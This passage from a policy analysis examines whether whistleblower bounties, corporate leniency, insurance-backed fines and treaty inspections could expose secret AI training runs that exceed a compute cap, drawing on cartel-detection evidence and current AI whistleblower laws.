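In *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013), Ormosi used a technique from ecology to estimate the share of colluding firms that authorities miss. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist can mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. If there are few, the lake holds many more fish than the biologist has caught. Ormosi applied this method to 588 firms that the European Commission discovered in cartels between 1985 and 2009, using the years in which each firm was caught. The results suggest that authorities discover less than a fifth of colluding firms.

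The method allows for differences between firms, but a convicted firm might also change its behaviour, either by no longer colluding or by hiding its next cartel better. Repeat catches would then be rare, and the method would overestimate the hidden population. If authorities watch past offenders more closely, the estimate would be too low.

*Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* surveys published estimates and opinions, most of which put the share of cartels uncovered since the Second World War between 10 and 33 per cent. Davies and Ormosi estimated that undetected cartels cause at least twice as much harm in total as detected ones.

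If authorities uncover between 10 and 33 per cent of cartels, and the risk is spread evenly over a seven-year life, the chance of detection during a two-year training run is between about 3 and 11 per cent. A yearly chance of 15 per cent, close to Bryant and Eckard's upper limit, would give about 28 per cent over two years. The 10 per cent in the worked example is therefore plausible by the standards of price-fixing. Even 28 per cent is below the 40 per cent at which a firm would report if offered all of its partners' fines.

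Cartel detection rates are an imperfect guide to the chance of catching a secret training run. Some of the cartels in these estimates came to light through informants, so the chance of detection without one was lower than the estimates suggest. Customers may also notice a cartel's suspicious prices, while a secret training run may have no customers until it is finished. But an authority could track the chips and electricity that a training run needs, whereas price-fixing needs no special equipment.

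### From an unused offer to a busy one

The United States has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but the first programme attracted only about one application a year. Spagnolo attributes this to the Department of Justice's wide discretion, which left firms unable to predict how it would treat them. In 1993 the department made full immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had begun, if the department did not yet have enough evidence for a conviction. The new policy also protected a confessing firm's executives if they cooperated, and from 1994 individuals could apply without their employer.

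Leniency applications rose to about two a month, according to a Justice Department official quoted by Levenstein and Suslow. A compute authority must likewise let a firm work out, before it confesses, what leniency it will get.

More leniency applications do not prove there are fewer cartels. Spagnolo points out that a programme that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions, while a rise in convictions could in principle reflect a rise in collusion. Spagnolo believes that leniency works but admits that nobody has shown this by counting cases.

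Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, through both discovery and internal collapse. But leniency was only one of several changes, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. After Mark Whitacre, an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI expose a cartel in lysine, another feed additive, authorities devoted more effort to international cartels. The European Commission also introduced its own leniency policy in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

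Cartels that ended with an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average. This could mean that immunity can break even well-established groups, or that most firms report only after many profitable years. Another possible explanation comes from a model by Harrington and Chang, which Levenstein and Suslow describe. In the model, tougher enforcement destroys the weakest cartels at once, leaving more durable ones for the authorities to catch, so the average life of discovered cartels rises for a time. Consistent with this, the cartels that authorities caught most recently had lasted longer than those they caught between 1995 and 1998.

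An authority enforcing a compute limit needs reports within the first months of a training run, so a confession after ten years would come far too late. There are few price-fixing cases in which immunity produced reports that quickly.

### The truck makers

In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel that had coordinated the prices of medium and heavy trucks and delayed passing on the cost of stricter emissions rules. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts that MAN revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which spared it a fine of about €1.2 billion. At least three other groups, Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco, cooperated later and received reductions in their fines that depended on how early and how fully they did so.

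MAN avoided a fine equal to about 41 per cent of what the other firms paid, but it received no payment. If the Commission had also paid it 30 per cent of their fines, MAN would have collected about €0.9 billion. A reward of 100 per cent would have been €2.93 billion.

The case also shows that European authorities can fine one company as much as the $1 billion in the worked example, though they rarely do. Levenstein and Suslow cite Commission figures for 2008, when it fined 34 companies a total of €2.27 billion, an average of about €67 million each. At that level, even a reward equal to all the partners' fines would be tiny compared with each firm's $4 billion share of the joint gain.

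Truck makers, like AI developers, are large companies in a concentrated industry and have much to lose from a public scandal. MAN's report shows that such a company will turn in its rivals without being paid to. However, the cartel had already run for a long time when MAN reported it, and MAN could keep selling trucks after the cartel ended, while a developer that reported its rivals might lose its model.

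### What paid informants have achieved

Governments have more experience of paying individuals than of paying companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their tips. Beri and Baker report that its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. If all of that had qualified for awards, informants would have been entitled to between $0.4 billion and $1.2 billion.

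The fines on the three firms in the worked example would total about three quarters of what the SEC programme recovered in more than a decade. At the SEC's highest rate, a single insider could claim $900 million, three times the bounty considered earlier.

According to Idowu and colleagues, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) view the American experience favourably and take it to suggest that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. This is evidence about detection, and the problem Spagnolo identified with leniency applies here too. The SEC might have discovered some of the offences without paying anyone, and the money recovered does not show how many frauds the programme prevented. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a reward became available to only some of their employees.

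The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the federal government, also lets informants share in the money recovered. It is a weaker comparison for a compute limit because the government is the victim and can usually measure its loss. A secret training run might have no identifiable victim and no money to recover, so an informant's reward would have to come from a penalty or public funds.

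Employees have exposed cartels as well. Levenstein and Suslow say that whistleblowers triggered the investigations into cartels in chemical shipping, ferrosilicon, citric acid and lysine. They add that whistleblowers sometimes received immunity when their employers or former employers did not.

The European Union has relied more on protection than on rewards. A 2019 directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and the Commission runs an encrypted service for anonymous tips. Protection could matter more than the size of a reward to someone who expects to work in AI for decades, but it doesn't offset the money a firm might offer them to stay quiet.

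### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is closer to a secret training run because it involves the same kind of hardware. Beri and Baker note that smuggling to China has become a national security issue since the United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022. They suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

A smuggling chain may run through several companies, and evaders of a compute limit might buy chips through the same kinds of middlemen. But a middleman does not need to know who will use the chips, and can leave once they are delivered. Partners in a training run have to keep the machines working together for months, so more people learn of the whole scheme and have more time to report it. A poor record of catching smugglers would therefore show how easily a training coalition might obtain its chips,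 but would not prove that the coalition could stay hidden.

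## Are the rewards now on offer large enough?

The AI laws in force in December 2026 protect some informants from retaliation, but none pays them for reporting. The closest thing to a reward programme is an American bill on chip smuggling. In the three-firm example, a reward had to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to make an insider's silence expensive, and billions to make a firm report its partners. Rewards paid as a share of fines could reach these sums only if the fines were far larger than most AI laws allow.

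### What the law offers an informant

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already apply to large developers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar transparency duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would reward people who report illegal exports of American chips.

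| Measure | Who may report | Protection | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff | Ban on retaliation; encrypted channel to the EU's AI Office | None | Protection in force since August 2026 |
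| RAISE Act | Workers covered by New York's general labour law | Ban on retaliation under that law | None | In force from January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Ban on retaliation; no waiver by contract | None | Bill |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Almost anyone with original information | Confidentiality; ban on retaliation | 10–30% of fines collected | Bill that has passed the Senate |

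The Senate passed the chips bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A month earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us, which lists it as the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The latest action on the tracker for the Senate's version is "Held at the desk", meaning the House has received the bill but has neither sent it to a committee nor voted on it.

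An older law matters more than SB 53 for someone in California who wants to report a secret training run. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within their company. The Institute mainly criticizes the section for not covering dangers that break no law. This gap would hardly matter under a compute cap, because the run itself would be illegal. SB 53 would not protect the technicians and chip buyers who know most about a dispersed run, because assessing safety risks is not their job.

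Secrecy agreements are a bigger obstacle. In 2024, news broke that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose equity they had already earned unless they signed lifelong promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but that the threat of enforcement can silence people anyway. A 2016 federal law protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore lawfully hand over evidence of a secret run, but would have to know that this exception exists.

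### What a share of the fine would be worth

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction that the authority collects. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so if California paid informants 30 per cent, which it does not, the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation.

A $300,000 reward might help someone who expected to lose a year's salary, but three firms that jointly stood to gain $12 billion could easily match it. Paying that amount to each of 41 insiders would cost them $12.3 million, about 0.1 per cent of the gain. At the discount and detection rates used earlier, each insider would need only about $15,000 a quarter to turn down the reward. A firm would need about 12,000 informed employees before the cost of keeping them quiet made it want to confess in exchange for immunity. The RAISE Act would change little, because its fines are capped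 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a firm with a turnover of $70 billion a year, the maximum is $2.1 billion, and an informant who received 10 to 30 per cent of that would collect between $210 million and $630 million. EU law provides no such reward and the AI Act sets no compute cap, so these figures only illustrate how large rewards could be under a cap with fines on that scale.

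The next table applies these fines to three firms of that size, which share a gain of $12 billion and face a 10 per cent chance of outside detection. The last row uses the AI Act's highest rate, 7 per cent of turnover, which applies to banned uses of AI.

| Fine on each firm | 10–30% of one firm's fine, for an insider | 30% of partners' fines, for a firm | 100% of partners' fines, for a firm | Value of a firm's silence |
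|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (SB 53) | $0.1–0.3m | $0.6m | $2m | $3.6bn |
| $2.1bn (3% of turnover) | $210–630m | $1.3bn | $4.2bn | $3.4bn |
| $4.9bn (7% of turnover) | $490m–1.5bn | $2.9bn | $9.8bn | $3.1bn |

If fines are 3 per cent of turnover, the coalition breaks only if an informing firm receives most of its partners' fines. Even if fines are 7 per cent of turnover, a reward of 30 per cent of the partners' fines is slightly too small. Rewarding employees who inform is more promising. With a bounty of $630 million, a firm would do better to confess in return for immunity alone once six employees knew the secret, provided they were confident of being paid. With a bounty of $210 million, the same would be true once 17 knew.

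But turnover is a poor measure of what some developers can gain. A start-up with $1 billion in revenue and much more from investors would face a fine of $30 million at the 3 per cent rate, and an insider could expect at most $9 million of it. To make rewards work against young companies, an authority would have to base the fine on something else, such as the cost of the computing or the company's market value.

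The chips bill has a similar limit. American export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The maximum fine on a $100 million transaction would be $200 million, which would give an informant between $20 million and $60 million. If evaders had smuggled all the hardware for Rahman's $31 million run, the maximum reward would be about $18 million, and for the $1.6 million run it would be less than $1 million. If they had bought the chips lawfully and used them at home, nobody could claim a reward, because the bill covers exports and not training.

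Rahman therefore proposes a parallel programme that would pay for reports of unauthorised training. The programme could copy the chips bill's procedures as well as its reward percentages. The bill would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to investigate a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Those deadlines address a common reason for staying silent, the belief that nobody will act. But 60 days is a third of a six-month training run, so a compute authority would need to move faster.

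### What the treaty proposals would add

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would protect more people than any of these laws. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. It protects reports of planned violations as well as completed ones, which matters because a run takes months to exceed the cap. The treaty would void secrecy agreements that restrict such reports and require participating countries to offer informants asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

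The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no cash reward for informants. The relevant article promises "incentives", and the commentary on another article suggests financial ones, but Scher and colleagues warn that paying informants could look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries. They expect some people to report out of their own fear of the technology. That is plausible for engineers who joined a secret project reluctantly, but a coalition would try not to hire such people.

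The draft also protects only individuals. It provides no leniency for a firm that reports its partners, so a firm that wanted to leave a coalition would have to rely on whatever its own government offered. That omission would weaken the treaty, because leniency gives partners who distrust one another a reason to report first. A country could add leniency to its domestic law without changing the treaty.

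After a report, a country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Rahman's run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 34 sites, so inspectors could not visit them all in one year under that limit. They might not need to, because an informant who knew how the sites were connected could direct them to the most important ones. But some newer training methods keep working when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together.

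*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that a country is obeying rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record the chips' data traffic or power consumption. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. The methods support one another because anyone who tampers with a monitoring device needs accomplices, any of whom might talk.

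The great advantage of whistleblower programmes is that they are ready to use, whereas the technical methods still need years of research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could set one up in less than a year. There are also many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit most data centre and supply staff.

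Baker and colleagues' main doubt is whether a determined violator could get by with a small, loyal and closely watched group. Payment might help, and they include it among the possible incentives, but they do not say how large it should be. To discourage false claims, they suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. That is sensible for a site that inspectors can enter, but an informant inside a closed military base might tell the truth and never be paid.

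AI agents could replace human staff and would not respond to a bounty. To address this, Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train their agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A coalition could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the plan. This might make automation less useful for keeping the plan secret, though a single engineer might be enough to remove the training.

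### Fine-insured bounties

Hanson's system of fine-insured bounties goes further than any of these proposals. The fine goes to whoever proves the violation, and the law requires anyone who might commit one to carry insurance that guarantees payment. Insurers would set premiums according to risk, so a company with a large stock of chips would pay more, but could lower its premium by letting the insurer inspect them.

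The insurance addresses the risk that an informant paid from collected fines loses its share because the violator goes bankrupt. This risk is serious when the fine is large enough to ruin the firm and other creditors have claims on its assets. Suppose three firms share a gain of $12 billion and each faces a fine of $2 billion but can pay at most $1 billion. A firm that reported and received everything collected from its two partners would get $2 billion. Staying silent would be worth $3.5 billion, so the coalition would hold. If insurers had to pay the missing $1 billion for each partner, the reward would rise to $4 billion and every firm would do better to report.

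The insurers would also have a reason to watch their clients closely, because they would lose money on every exposed run. They might notice a suspicious electricity bill sooner than a government office would, which would give the authority a second set of inspectors at no public cost.

An insurer that found a secret run would not want to report it, because the report would require it to pay. It would prefer to quietly make the client stop. That would end the danger for a while, though the client could start again with another insurer. If the run was almost finished, the insurer might even decide it was cheapest to say nothing.

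Insurance would also let a group profit by reporting itself, which Spagnolo's limit on rewards prevents. If insurers paid instead of the partners, two firms could take part in a cheap illegal run while the third reported it, collected $4 billion and shared the money with them. The insurers would need a right to recover the money from the two guilty firms, but could recover only what those firms had, so they would demand collateral or refuse to cover companies with few assets.

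Honest developers would bear part of the cost. If an insurer expected one client in a hundred to be exposed each year and to leave $1 billion unpaid, it would have to charge each client at least $10 million a year. A large developer could afford that but a university laboratory could not, so the requirement would have to apply only to owners of large groups of chips. Evaders who used small, unregistered sites might then carry no insurance, and some other fund would have to pay the people who reported them.

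Private insurance would probably fail for the largest prizes. The $1 trillion example required fines of more than $143 billion per firm, which few insurers could guarantee, so the government would have to guarantee them instead. Taxpayers would then pay the informant if the violators went bankrupt, just as they would if the authority had promised a fixed reward from public funds.

Large private bounties have other drawbacks. People would have a reason to spy on their employers, and some might copy code or a finished model to prove their case. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could let companies obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. A bounty should therefore reward evidence given confidentially to the authority, not evidence that the informant publishes or sells.

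### When a government protects the run

All these rewards depend on the authority being able to fine the violators. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against governments, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another.

A single protected partner can weaken the incentive to inform. Suppose one of three firms is in a country that refuses to collect the $2 billion fine. An informant elsewhere, entitled to all of its partners' fines, would then receive $2 billion instead of $4 billion. Since staying silent is worth $3.4 billion to it, the coalition would hold, and the authority would need to raise the fine on the remaining partner to about $3.3 billion to break it. The protected firm could still collect $4 billion by reporting the other two, more than the $3.6 billion it could expect from silence.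 To prevent that, its government would have to forbid the firm to report or threaten it with something worse than losing the reward.

If a government organises the whole run, it can provide what a private conspiracy lacks by enforcing the partners' agreement, holding their deposits, dividing the gains and imprisoning anyone who talks. Partners also have much less reason to fear that another will report first, because nobody in their own country will accept the report. The government can also choose staff it has already vetted for military work.

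Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* argues that a powerful country could extend its bounties abroad. The United States already applies its laws on bribery, finance and exports to some foreign conduct. It could similarly fine any developer that does business with Americans and pay the fine to whoever reported the offence, wherever it took place. This might work against a company that operates from a haven but depends on American customers or banks. But a project funded by a foreign army may have no customers to lose and no assets that an American court can seize.

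Extinction Bounties argues that such enforcement is very unlikely to cause armed conflict, partly because it would affect only a few thousand researchers. The small number is weak evidence, because a government that regarded its AI programme as vital to national defence might react strongly to losing even ten of them.

#### Asylum

Without fines, the informant's reward would have to come from another government's budget. The size of the reward needed depends heavily on the risk of arrest. Suppose an engineer would want $50 million to give up a career and a country, and would consider arrest as bad as losing $500 million (both figures are invented). If the engineer would be paid only after escaping, and saw a 20 per cent chance of being arrested first, the reward would have to be at least $175 million. If a safer route cut that chance to 5 per cent, about $76 million would be enough.

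Asylum provides part of that safety. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, an American category for people who help with criminal or terrorism investigations. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but Scher and colleagues think countries might need to amend or supplement it to cover AI informants.

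However, asylum helps only those who can leave. A government can confiscate the passports of everyone on a secret project and keep watch on their families. The draft treaty would forbid punishing relatives, but a government breaking the treaty would probably ignore that provision. An engineer's sudden disappearance would also alert the project's managers, who could move the chips before inspectors arrived.

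#### A safe way to talk

Baker and colleagues propose a channel that employees could use without fleeing. Countries would regularly send relevant employees to meet foreign or international inspectors in a building the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so watchers outside could not tell who had said something important. Employees could also compare their government's declarations with what they knew from their work.

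A dishonest government could send people who knew nothing, or impostors. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could check names against published research and compare the size of each team with what the work normally requires. The impostors might also expose the deception themselves. But the visits depend on the suspected government's cooperation. A refusal would be suspicious, and the treaty could treat it as a violation, but it would not reveal what the government was hiding.

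#### Reporting to a rival

A rival government has the strongest reason to pay, since it has the most to lose from a secret training run. It also has intelligence officers who know how to contact people abroad, and the list of people to approach is fairly short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

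The suspected country would find such a payment hard to distinguish from espionage. Its courts might treat a person who reported a treaty violation as a traitor, and the two governments might begin bidding for each other's engineers. The rival might also prefer to learn from the run instead of stopping it, and so keep the evidence and copy the methods when the informant had expected it to expose the violation publicly.

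Paying through an international body would avoid some of these problems, but reporting to that body would be risky under the draft treaty. The body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so an engineer who reported working on either government's secret run would indirectly be sending evidence to that government. The body must also protect informants' identities, but in a small project the details of a report could be enough to identify its source.

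The same two governments could also prevent an inspection. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and the United States and China are its first members, so either could block a visit to its own site. The other could then respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with the cyberattacks or military strikes that the draft permits against projects to build superintelligence. The prospect of a strike might deter the government from starting the run. It could also silence an engineer who would report the project to stop it, but not if doing so might get colleagues killed.
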